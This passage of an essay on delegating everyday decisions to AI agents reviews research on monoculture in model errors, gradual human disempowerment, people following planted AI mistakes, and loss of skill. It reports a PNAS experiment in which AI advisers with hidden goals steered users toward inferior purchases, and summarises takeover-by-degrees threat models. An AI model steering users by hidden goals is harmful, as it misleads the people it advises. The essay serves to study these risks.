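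The correlation probably overstates the problem. Spiro measured each error as the difference between the forecast and what happened. If three sensible forecasters all give an event a 20% chance and it happens, they are all wrong by the same amount without sharing any flaw. Jo (2026) argues more generally in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that the amount of monoculture that researchers find depends on how much agreement they expect from independent models, and on which models and questions they compare.

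Spiro also found no sign that people on the forecasting site Metaculus had adopted the models' errors after ChatGPT appeared, although the test could have missed a small effect. These forecasters were more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno think that personalized systems, varied prompts and distrust of AI could keep less expert users' decisions from converging.

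### From missed complaints to catastrophe

These changes don't amount to a catastrophe, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future through many small changes like them, even if no AI system seizes power.

Kulveit and colleagues observe that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, but not automatically. People steer them deliberately by voting, choosing what to buy, boycotting and striking. They also steer them without trying to, because these systems have always needed human workers and human judgment. As AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken. A strike, for example, doesn't threaten a company with no human staff. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on their citizens' taxes and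 cooperation.

When an institution fails, people normally use another one to restrain it, as when voters demand a law to restrain a company. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this will keep working, because economic power also shapes politics and culture. The company may influence both the law and what voters think is wrong. In their account, people eventually can no longer command resources or change outcomes, and the loss becomes effectively irreversible.

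*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes how an institution might lose the means to correct its mistakes. Officials treat human judgment as slow and expensive, so they bypass it, and each time they do, the institution becomes less able to exercise it. People keep the vote but gradually lose the expertise and standing to challenge decisions.

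*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets two conditions for permanent disempowerment. People must lose meaningful influence, and they must permanently lack any realistic way to regain it. The second condition is much harder to meet.

Routine delegation is only part of this path. Someone whose agent buys the groceries still has an income and a vote, and can go back to doing the shopping. A government could also stop depending on its citizens' work even if everyone chose their own groceries. Delegation contributes mainly by making people slower to notice that institutions are failing them, so they don't use the influence they still have. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) suggests a possible link between routine delegation and the rest of the path. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone, even if the combined work reflects human values less well.

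The evidence gets weaker as the argument proceeds. Researchers have measured the drop in contact between users and software maintainers, the products that agents favor in mock shops, and the overlap between different models' errors. The claims about prices and incomes rest mainly on theory and simulations. Shopping through agents is still at an early stage. According to MarTech's *The real risk in agentic commerce*, OpenAI's Instant Checkout went live in September 2025 and was gone by March 2026. The later steps, in which people cannot correct their governments and never regain the ability, are conjecture. Historical comparisons and reasoning about incentives make these steps conceivable but provide little evidence of how likely they are.

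### What could still correct the mistakes

A developer can correct a shared model for all its users with one update, whereas people who decide for themselves have to correct their mistakes individually. In the insurance example, if these people take two weeks to correct each of their 50,000 mistakes, they spend a total of 100,000 weeks being wrong. The shared model's average of 10,000 mistakes matches that total only if each one lasts ten weeks. A mass failure would also be easy to notice. This objection is less persuasive for small mistakes that nobody reports, such as overvaluing tomatoes. Updates can also introduce shared mistakes, as the change in Gemini's favorite row suggests.

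Agents might also detect faults faster than people do. *Consumer Search and Social Learning in Agentic Markets* (2026) points out that agents can make it cheaper to collect and summarize customers' experiences after a purchase. If a household finds bad spinach, its agent could report it the same day, and thousands of households that would never bother to complain could do this. That would improve on the present, at least for faults that somebody in the household can see.

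Agents are a less dependable check on other agents. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which examines AI systems that write, defend and test software, cites a study of twelve models and 224 programming problems. Programs from different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. As a result, a majority vote among five programs improved reliability less than half as much as it would have with independent failures. The paper also cites evidence that more capable models' errors overlap more, and that a model judging others' work favors models similar to itself.

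Personal agents could also represent their users, for instance by pressing a regulator to act. *Individual AI representatives don’t solve Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that this would help slightly, but points out that companies and states also pursue their own goals. They would presumably have capable AI systems too.

Courts, the press and competition would also remain, but they depend on people bringing cases, tipping off reporters and taking their business elsewhere. According to Qureshi, Rose Hadshar, a researcher at Forethought, thinks that law, elections, public pressure and the threat of strikes could formally remain but lose most of their effect. She is concerned about a world in which a small elite no longer needs other people to carry out even the largest projects. That would require AI to replace workers on a huge scale, which is a much bigger change than people delegating their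 errands.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that makes the problem worse but leave out the opposition from society that could slow or reverse it. People may react before a predicted change arrives, as when customers who expect a bank to fail cause a run on it. But Jedlička thinks some of the worst disruption could come from people's reactions to the AI they expect, as well as from advanced AI itself.

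This objection is strongest against the catastrophic version of the argument. People would notice if they lost their jobs or if their government ignored them, even without reading an agent's records. They are much less likely to organize against a surplus of tomatoes or a benefits form that only agents read. Problems like these could persist for years because nobody complained, even though people could still fix them.

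## Whether people still check what an agent proposes

People can only complain about mistakes they notice, and they can usually first notice an agent's mistake when it proposes something. To measure whether people do, researchers give participants an AI system that is sometimes wrong, or that favors one option for no particular reason, and count how often participants reject or change its answer. In the experiments so far, participants have mostly gone along with the AI. It is harder to tell how many of them stopped thinking, because some would have made the same mistake alone and others had a decent reason to agree.

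### Puzzles with planted mistakes

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using seven puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball. Participants with access to AI had a chatbot running GPT-4o next to each puzzle, which they could use as much as they liked or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, always with a short explanation. Participants then typed in whatever answer they wanted.

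In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone in a laboratory and 238 had the chatbot.

| Condition | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI available and correct | 71.0% |
| AI available and wrong | 31.5% |

People with the chatbot consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. They followed 92.7% of the correct answers they saw and 79.8% of the wrong ones, so they did some checking but rejected only about one wrong answer in five. Their average confidence was 77.0%, 11.7 points higher than that of people working alone, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong. Participants who got more of the wrong answers were not reliably less confident.

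The 79.8% figure overstates how gullible people were, because the chatbot's wrong answer was always the intuitive one, such as 10 cents for the ball, which many people reach without any help. At the rates in this experiment, people given 1,000 puzzles on which the chatbot was wrong would consult it on 528 and follow it on about 421. They would get 685 wrong, compared with 542 for people working alone. The faulty chatbot therefore adds about 143 errors, roughly a third of the number of times people followed it. In most of the other cases where people followed it, they would probably have been wrong anyway.

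Some of these people presumably thought of 10 cents, saw that the chatbot agreed and moved on. Shaw and Nave count that as surrender, but a person who never doubted their first answer wasn't deliberating in the first place. The 143 extra errors, still a large number, are better evidence that AI replaced people's own thinking.

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes. A participant one standard deviation higher in trust had about 3.5 times the odds of doing so. Participants who scored higher on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers. In the survey on delegation, trust was also the best predictor of willingness to delegate. The people most willing to use agents may therefore be the least likely to catch an agent's mistakes.

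### Less time, or a reason to care

In the second experiment, 485 people had the chatbot for every puzzle except one, and about half of them had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On the puzzle without AI, the time limit reduced the share of people who got it right from 46.9% to 32.6%. On the puzzles with AI, accuracy fell from 51.9% to 38.9%.

Hurried people did not rely on the AI more by the simplest measures, although Shaw and Nave had expected them to. They consulted it slightly less often than people with unlimited time, and followed 72.3% of its wrong answers, compared with 74.6%. But when they rejected a wrong answer, they were less likely to find the right one. Across all three experiments, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong rejected its answer and found the right one 19.7% of the time. Under time pressure they did so only 6.2% of the time, and another 13.8% of the time they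 rejected its answer but still got the puzzle wrong. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer, which may explain some of these failures. Rejecting a proposal corrects a mistake only if the person has enough time to find a better answer.

In the third experiment, about half of the 450 participants were given a reason to check. They earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately after each puzzle whether they had been right. This group overrode 42.3% of the wrong answers they saw, compared with 20.0% in the other group. They also followed slightly more of the correct answers, 92.2% compared with 87.6%, so they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and a household with a shopping agent gets little of either when it approves a purchase.

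Even people with rewards and feedback did much worse when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot, solving 45.5% of the puzzles instead of 64.2%. Participants also rated their confidence in each answer. They were more often right about answers they felt sure of, but they were about as confident when the chatbot had made a planted mistake as when it had been right.

### How often the AI has to be right

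The results also show how reliable the AI would need to be for access to help. Let p be the share of puzzles on which the AI is right. If people behaved as they did in the first experiment, the share they solved with AI would be 71.0p + 31.5(1 − p). This equals the unaided 45.8% when

p = (45.8 − 31.5) / (71.0 − 31.5) = 14.3 / 39.5 ≈ 0.36

Access to the AI would therefore help on average if it was right more than about 36% of the time. The same calculation for the third experiment gives quite different thresholds for the two groups.

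| Group | Unaided | AI correct | AI wrong | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% | 36% |
| Third experiment, no rewards or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% | 31% |
| Third experiment, rewards and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% | 53% |

The break-even point is higher for people with rewards and feedback because they did well without help and so had more to lose from a bad adviser. The 53% figure is rough because the unaided result comes from one puzzle per person, and its margin of error alone would allow a break-even point anywhere from about 34% to 71%.

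Most current AI systems would easily exceed these thresholds on simple puzzles. If the AI had been right 97% of the time, the people in the first experiment would have solved about 70% of the puzzles, while someone who copied every answer without reading it would have solved 97%. People would have missed far more puzzles by not asking the AI than by trusting it too much, which supports Shaw and Nave's concession that surrender can be the best policy.

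The calculation assumes that people would use the AI in the same way however accurate it was, and they surely wouldn't. Many would stop using an AI if they could see it was wrong almost two thirds of the time. People would probably check a very reliable AI less carefully than they checked this one, so they would miss a larger share of its rare mistakes. The average also gives every mistake the same weight, however serious it is.

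### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

People had to give an answer in Shaw and Nave's experiments, but outside the laboratory they can often put a decision off. Someone who can't tell which of two insurance policies is better can wait until they have asked a friend. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments on whether AI makes people less willing to admit that they don't know something.

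Their 3,132 participants answered six difficult questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and could always decline to answer. The researchers picked details that people rarely write about online. They also picked a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that almost always answered the questions incorrectly. In some conditions, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

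| Experiment | How people got AI advice | Money at stake | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request | No | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request | No | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request | No | 17% | 1% |
| 2 | On request | Yes | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | No | 32% | 2% |
| 3 | On request | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| 4 | Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| 4 | Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

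People with access to AI answered more questions but got fewer right than people without it. In the second experiment, their rate of correct answers was 10%, compared with 28% for people without AI, when no money was at stake, and 17% compared with 33% when money was at stake. Having money at stake made people ask the AI for advice less often. In the third experiment, which reminded them of the stakes before every question, it also made them decline to answer slightly more often. But even with money at stake, people with AI said "I don't know" far less often than people without it.

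Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain the change, because the advice was usually wrong. This is a little unfair to the participants, who didn't know the advice was wrong and could reasonably expect a chatbot to know about a film. Three more capable models that the researchers tried were often right about everything except the hardest question. People also don't normally say they don't know something they have just looked up.

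If a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10 cents, answering is worthwhile only when the answer is more than 50% likely to be right. In the second experiment, average confidence with money at stake was 73.5 with AI and 37.7 without it. If these ratings can be read roughly as percentages, answering was a sensible bet for the people with AI, given what they believed. Their mistake was overconfidence, which the fluent answer on the screen seems to have caused. The fourth experiment makes this more worrying, because unrequested advice had much the same effect. A shopping agent that always presents a full basket also gives its users an answer before they have decided whether they know what they want.

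### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

Many of the decisions people leave to agents have no right answer, unlike a puzzle or a film question. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that in such cases the agent does the work while the expert still makes the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* (Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, October 2026) reports a randomized trial of this assumption.

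The study's 50 participants specialized in causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each spent about an hour with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, analyzing data from a fictional farming cooperative. The cooperative was paying for advice to its farms, and participants had to estimate how much the advice raised productivity and recommend whether to extend the program to every farm or end it.

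*AI advice and expert judgment* (Turner, 2026) lists four choices about method that the work involved, each with two defensible options. Analysts could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield per unit of operating cost. They could compare farms' results directly, after adjusting for differences between farms, or compare how the results had changed over time. They could assess all the cooperative's farms or only those enrolled in the program, and could give every farm equal weight or count bigger producers more heavily. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favor. The agent had instructions to argue honestly for that option and to change its mind if the data clearly went against it. The analysts did not know about the coin flips or the instructions.

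On the four choices about method, participants picked the option the agent favored 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. An option was therefore picked 72 percentage points more often when the agent favored it than when the agent favored the alternative. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect.

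The agent's influence on the final recommendation was smaller and less certain. Analysts chose a recommendation 17 percentage points more often when the agent favored it, which means they sided with the agent about 58% of the time. If the agent had no influence, chance would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time (p = 0.069). The four earlier choices may have mattered more. In an exploratory analysis, the options the agent had favored on those choices alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. An analyst who wasn't swayed by the agent's recommendation could therefore still reach it by using the methods the agent favored.

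The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the trial. Registering a plan in advance prevents researchers from choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. The late registration can hardly explain a 72-point effect, but it is a reason to be more cautious about the borderline effects.

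It is less clear that the analysts did anything wrong. Both options were defensible, so an analyst with no strong preference lost nothing by taking the agent's suggestion. The harm would come from many analysts getting the same suggestion. KIberblick reports that when the researchers gave the agent no side to favor, it chose the same five options in 91% of its runs. A hundred teams using it might then appear to have reached the same conclusion independently. Turner, a data scientist, worries that an analysis can look sound while depending on choices its author barely considered.

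The agent also seems to have prevented many outright errors. 凤凰网 reports serious flaws in method or code in 55% of analyses done without AI and 6% of those done with it. The median time was 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. This comparison was not randomized, because the coin flips decided only which side the agent took, and all 50 analysts in the trial used the agent. The people who worked without AI may have been less skilled or less careful, so it is safer to treat the difference as suggestive. But the difference is large and fits the puzzle results. People make fewer mistakes with an AI that is usually right, but they also follow it on choices that have no right answer.

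### Persuaded, or not paying attention?

Analysts may have sided with the agent because they weighed its case and were convinced, or because they never really considered the alternative. Those who were persuaded did deliberate to some extent, even if a coin flip decided which arguments they heard. Herdağdelen and colleagues do not claim to know which explanation is right, and there is some evidence for each.

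KIberblick reports that analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives in 39% of the decisions. In 77%, the agent stated its preference before the analyst had stated one. Persuasion is a more likely explanation than inattention or indifference, because analysts also gave up views they had already formed. When they had taken a side and the agent disagreed, they switched 60% of the time, 53 percentage points more often than when it agreed with them. Some may simply have deferred to an agent that sounded sure of itself.

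The analysts' explanations don't settle the question. Asked afterwards to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. But people defending a statistical method normally give reasons for it without naming the colleague who suggested it, and an analyst who chose yield per hectare independently might have given the same standard argument. The near-verbatim passages are harder to explain this way. As in the taste test where people justified jams they had not picked, a fluent explanation is poor evidence of how someone reached a decision.

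A clearer case of persuasion comes from an experiment that Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in September 2026. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes the experiment, in which 233 participants considered everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a quarrel with a close friend. The researchers gave each decision four options and designed one to be the best. The inferior purchases included an oversold product and one that locked the buyer into a subscription. Participants rated the options, discussed them with an AI adviser for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

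One group of participants had a neutral adviser. A second group's adviser had a hidden goal. It scored 100 points for steering the user to a particular inferior option, 50 for any other inferior option and 0 for the best one. A third group's adviser had the same goal and a set of established influence tactics. The two advisers with the hidden goal raised the odds that people would prefer an inferior option by roughly five to eight times. Preferences shifted by up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for emotional problems.

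Adding manipulation tactics to the hidden goal did not reliably increase the effect, so the hidden goal alone was enough. In purchasing decisions, 79% to 87% of participants still called the misaligned advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. Some participants mentioned, unprompted, that the adviser might have ulterior motives. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), the study's preprint, explains that the choices were hypothetical to avoid exposing participants to real risks, but people may examine a subscription more closely when they have to pay for it.

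This experiment is closer to shopping than the puzzles are, and it resembles the case of a platform whose own agent favors the platform's products. It also suggests that paying attention may not be enough to prevent persuasion, since people who spend ten turns discussing a fitness tracker are hardly approving it by reflex. People can also be persuaded while doing another task. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes a study of more than 2,500 people in which biased autocomplete suggestions shifted people's attitudes as they wrote. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* adds that the topics included the death penalty and fracking, and that warning people about the bias beforehand did not prevent the shift.

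### When the agent acts

In all of these experiments, a person made the final decision. The analysts' agent wrote code and did the calculations, but the analysts still submitted the report. When an agent acts for its users, they may not enter an answer themselves and may have much less to compare the result with.

The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* describes a marketplace in which AI agents traded on behalf of Anthropic's staff. Some agents ran on Claude Opus and others on Haiku, a weaker model that got noticeably worse prices. Yet people rated the fairness of their deals almost equally, at an average of 4.06 with Haiku and 4.05 with Opus. Of the 28 people who had used both models in different rounds, 11 preferred the round with Haiku. A person who gets a slightly bad price can read the record carefully and still not know what a better agent would have obtained,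 so the similar ratings were not a result of persuasion or inattention.

The best data on how people supervise agents come from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an analysis of how customers used its models in late 2025 and early 2026. By default, Claude Code users must approve each action, but they can choose to have all actions approved automatically. People who had used it fewer than 50 times did this in roughly 20% of sessions, while those who had used it about 750 times did so in over 40%.

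Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often. Users with about 10 sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns (a turn is the work Claude does between receiving an instruction and next stopping), and more experienced users did so in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that experienced users still oversaw Claude, but had moved from approving every step to intervening when something needed attention.

That is plausible, and it counts against the simple prediction that approving becomes a habit and people then stop watching. But the interruption rate is higher partly because users who have turned approvals off can't object by refusing a step, so they have to interrupt. Many interruptions also weren't corrections. About 32% were to supply missing technical context or correct Claude, and 17% were because it was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they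 do so to correct or inform Claude in only about 3% of turns. That could be excellent or very poor supervision, depending on how often Claude went wrong, which the data don't show.

The comparison is also between different people, since those who reach 750 sessions liked the product enough to keep using it and may have been more relaxed about approvals from the start. The figures come from one company's product, which people use overwhelmingly for writing software. Programmers can run the code to see whether it works, so they may have less need to read every step than someone whose agent is choosing a pension.

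In agents that other customers build on Anthropic's models, humans had some involvement in 87% of the actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that this is because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps. The agent can partly make up for this reduced involvement by asking questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and did so more often than people interrupted it, though it may not have asked about the right things.

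### From puzzles to grocery orders

Routine choices differ from these tasks in ways that could make people check either more or less. People may check a grocery order more closely because they know what they like to eat, whereas few remember the color of a uniform in a film. But they may also check it less closely, because they are probably thinking about something else when they approve it, while participants in an experiment know that they are there to answer questions.

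The planted mistakes were also far more common than an ordinary agent's would be. Shaw and Nave's chatbot was wrong about half the time, while a shopping agent might be wrong 3% of the time. If people overrode a fifth of that agent's mistakes, as participants did in the first puzzle experiment, about 2.4% of its choices would remain wrong. If they overrode 42%, as people with rewards and feedback did, 1.7% would remain wrong. People would probably override a smaller share than either when mistakes are this rare. But even if nobody checked, 3% of choices would be wrong, compared with the 5% that remained wrong when people chose for themselves in the earlier hypothetical example.

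One randomized trial did involve routine decisions, though at work. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested a Microsoft agent that helps security staff sort emails that colleagues have reported as possible scams, a job made up of many small decisions. Analysts with the agent identified up to 6.5 times as many real scams per minute as those without it, and their verdicts were 77% more accurate. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent. The results measure how well the analysts and the agent did together, not how often the analysts caught the agent's mistakes. The trial is still a useful corrective to the puzzle experiments because its agent had not been set up to fail.

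Knowledge of the task may help more with some mistakes than with others. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Iqbal (2026) reports on 20 professionals who thought aloud while using an agent to complete a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, so they completed less of the test. An Anthropic study of how people use Claude Code found that those who knew their subject recovered more easily from errors.

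This seems to conflict with the trial of 50 analysts, in which experience gave no reliable protection. But experts can recognize an invalid solution, and neither option in that trial was invalid, so the analysts had no error to find. Someone might notice at once that an agent has ordered the wrong size of printer cartridge but never question its decision to keep buying from the same shop. The comparison is tentative because Iqbal's participants were few and chose how much to delegate.

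A bigger difference is that these experiments mostly measure whether people catch a mistake before accepting it. Someone who approves too much spinach on Sunday can still find it rotting on Thursday and change the order. The closest equivalent in the puzzle experiments is the feedback after each answer, which, together with a small reward, doubled the rate at which people overrode the chatbot's mistakes. That feedback arrived within seconds and showed clearly which answer was wrong, whereas a household gets its feedback days later and has to work out whether to blame the agent, the person who approved the order or the plan to cook five nights a week.

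## What repeated delegation does to skill, effort and attention

Most of the experiments on checking lasted an hour or less, but a household with a shopping agent might approve 50 orders a year. Delegating for months could affect people in several ways. They might lose skill at a task, such as comparing insurance policies. They might keep the skill but become less willing to think hard, and give up on a comparison they could have finished. They might also lose track of their own aims, for instance by never asking whether they still want to cook five nights a week.

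Researchers have mostly measured skill, which they can score with a test, and have mostly studied doctors and students. The evidence closest to the household's situation is older and concerns electricity bills and forgotten subscriptions.

### Doctors on days without AI

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). Doctors use colonoscopies to find and remove adenomas, which are growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks suspected growths on the screen. They used it only on some days, so the researchers could compare the doctors' unaided performance before and after they started working with it. The 19 doctors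 averaged almost 28 years' experience.

In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

The study can't establish that AI caused the fall, because other things changed that winter. Poland suspended its national screening program on January 1, 2022, so the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex. But in a commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) thinks that other differences between the patients probably remain. She also notes that the researchers didn't report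 how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can greatly affect how much they find.

Even on days with the AI switched on, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, fewer than before the clinics had any AI. The difference could be due to chance. If it isn't, either the doctors relied on the tool so much that they did worse with it than they once had alone, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

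A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted patients with at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, which is simpler than counting adenomas.

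| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% (AI still in use on other days) |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% (AI removed) |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% (AI removed) |

Neither Norwegian group did reliably worse after losing the AI than before getting it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish doctors did worse because they were still using AI on other days, and that the effect may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the Polish doctors had lost attention more than skill. A doctor used to seeing a box around each growth may look less carefully on a day when no box will appear. Budzyń and colleagues similarly suggest that doctors who rely on AI become less motivated and focused without it.

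The Norwegian results do not rule out a loss of skill from relying on AI. AI made no reliable difference to the experienced doctors' detection rate, so they may have relied on it very little. Given the margin of error, their unaided rate could also have fallen from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large a fall as the one in Poland. The inexperienced doctors had roughly 17 more months of practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss.

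### Students who finish faster

The experienced doctors had learned their skill long before AI arrived, but students use AI while they are still learning. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* examines ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compares word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, in which the student must read a plot and move parts of it on the screen.

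In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent on word problems fell by 26.9% relative to graph problems. The fall was 31.3% in high school and 9.0% in middle school, and the researchers found no change among fifth graders. In college placement tests, students sped up on word problems only when unsupervised. If they had simply become quicker at word problems, they should have sped up under supervision too.

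The researchers then looked at test questions that the platform had assigned at random, to see what students remembered. Under supervision, students' odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. That would lower a 60% chance of a correct answer to about 53%. Without supervision, the odds rose by 85%, presumably because students could ask a chatbot during the test.

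The researchers never observed anyone using AI, though it is hard to think of anything else that would produce this whole pattern. The study times and test results came from different groups of students, so the researchers couldn't check whether the students who rushed were the ones who forgot. The 25% figure is based on 6,698 answers, and the true fall could be anywhere from 2% to 44%. Four of the five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. The study covers a longer period than any of the experiments, but new students arrive every year, so it can't show how long any one student's loss lasts.

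Experiments provide better evidence about cause. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* describes one by Bastani and colleagues, in which about 1,000 high-school students practiced mathematics over a semester. Those with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better during practice, but scored 17% lower than the other students in an exam without it. They may have failed to learn the material, rather than lost a skill they once had. That risk is smaller for an adult who has compared insurance policies for years than for someone who has used an agent since their first policy.

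### Giving up sooner

Willingness to think is harder to measure than skill, but skipping a problem at least shows that a person doesn't want to try it. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) measured skipping in three randomized trials with 1,222 Americans. Participants worked on fractions or reading questions, and some of them had GPT-5 in a sidebar. In the fraction trials, the researchers gave GPT-5 the answers beforehand, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the solution. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more problems. Pay didn't depend on performance, and participants could skip any problem without penalty.

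| Trial | People analyzed | Solved, after using AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| 2. Fractions | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| 3. Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues left out people who couldn't solve at least 3 of the 12 practice problems, but someone who couldn't do fractions could still pass with the AI's help. They excluded 43 people who worked alone and only 6 who had the AI. In the second trial they screened people with a short test beforehand, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The reading trial shows a clear difference in skipping, but it is the smallest of the three trials.

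In the second trial, 61% of those who had the AI said they used it mainly to get answers. When they later worked alone, they solved 65% of the problems and skipped 13%, while those who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76% and skipped 5%. These results don't show that hints are harmless, because people chose for themselves how to use the AI. Participants who said they had ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% for people who never had it. Ignoring the AI couldn't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably more able or more determined to begin with, although the groups had done about equally well on the short test.

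Liu and colleagues suggest that people who get answers within seconds start to find ordinary effort unusually tiring, and that people who never struggle with a problem don't find out what they can do. Both ideas are plausible, but the participants may also have been annoyed at losing a useful tool partway through a job that paid about $3. The sessions lasted around 15 minutes and the test came immediately afterwards. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody therefore knows whether the effect would last for hours or days, or whether daily use would strengthen it.

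A few studies have followed people for slightly longer. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that students who used AI averaged 0.89 on a programming assignment, compared with 0.69 for those who didn't. They scored lower on a quiz about the work, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.53 immediately afterwards and 0.39 compared with 0.52 two days later, so the gap lasted but hardly grew. Just after the session, 85% of the students who hadn't used AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who had. This is not very surprising, since people tend to remember less of what they didn't write.

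*Verification Learning Theory* (2026) cites a month-long study by Rani and colleagues in which people judged whether claims were true. Talking to an AI improved their judgments at the time, but their accuracy without it fell over the four weeks. Judging claims is closer to the skill people need for checking an agent, but the study had no comparison group, so the decline may have been due to boredom.

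Other results are weaker or point the other way. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for people who hadn't asked. The researchers randomly varied the cost of asking, but people still chose whether to ask, and those who did may have already been worse at puzzles. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes a randomized trial by Shen and Tamkin in which programmers with AI learned less about an unfamiliar software library. It also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues in which AI helped people while they had it and left no detectable loss of skill afterwards.

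Together, the trials make it fairly likely that people learn less from a task when they let an AI do it. They provide much less evidence that people lose skills they already have, or that using AI causes a lasting unwillingness to think.

### The bill nobody opens

Doctors and students need to be able to do the task themselves, but nobody is tested on routine shopping. A household that delegates it might still know how to shop but stop noticing what it spends. Companies automated some routine payments long before AI agents existed, and economists have studied what happened when people no longer had to look at the payments.

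Around 2005, utilities began offering automatic bill payment, which let customers pay without opening a bill. *Automatic Bill Payment and Salience Effects* (Sexton, 2015) tested whether signing up changed how much electricity they used. Sexton studied billing records from 1994 to 2010 at Santee Cooper, a publicly owned utility in South Carolina, according to ECD Online's *Consumers use more energy if they don't see the bill*.

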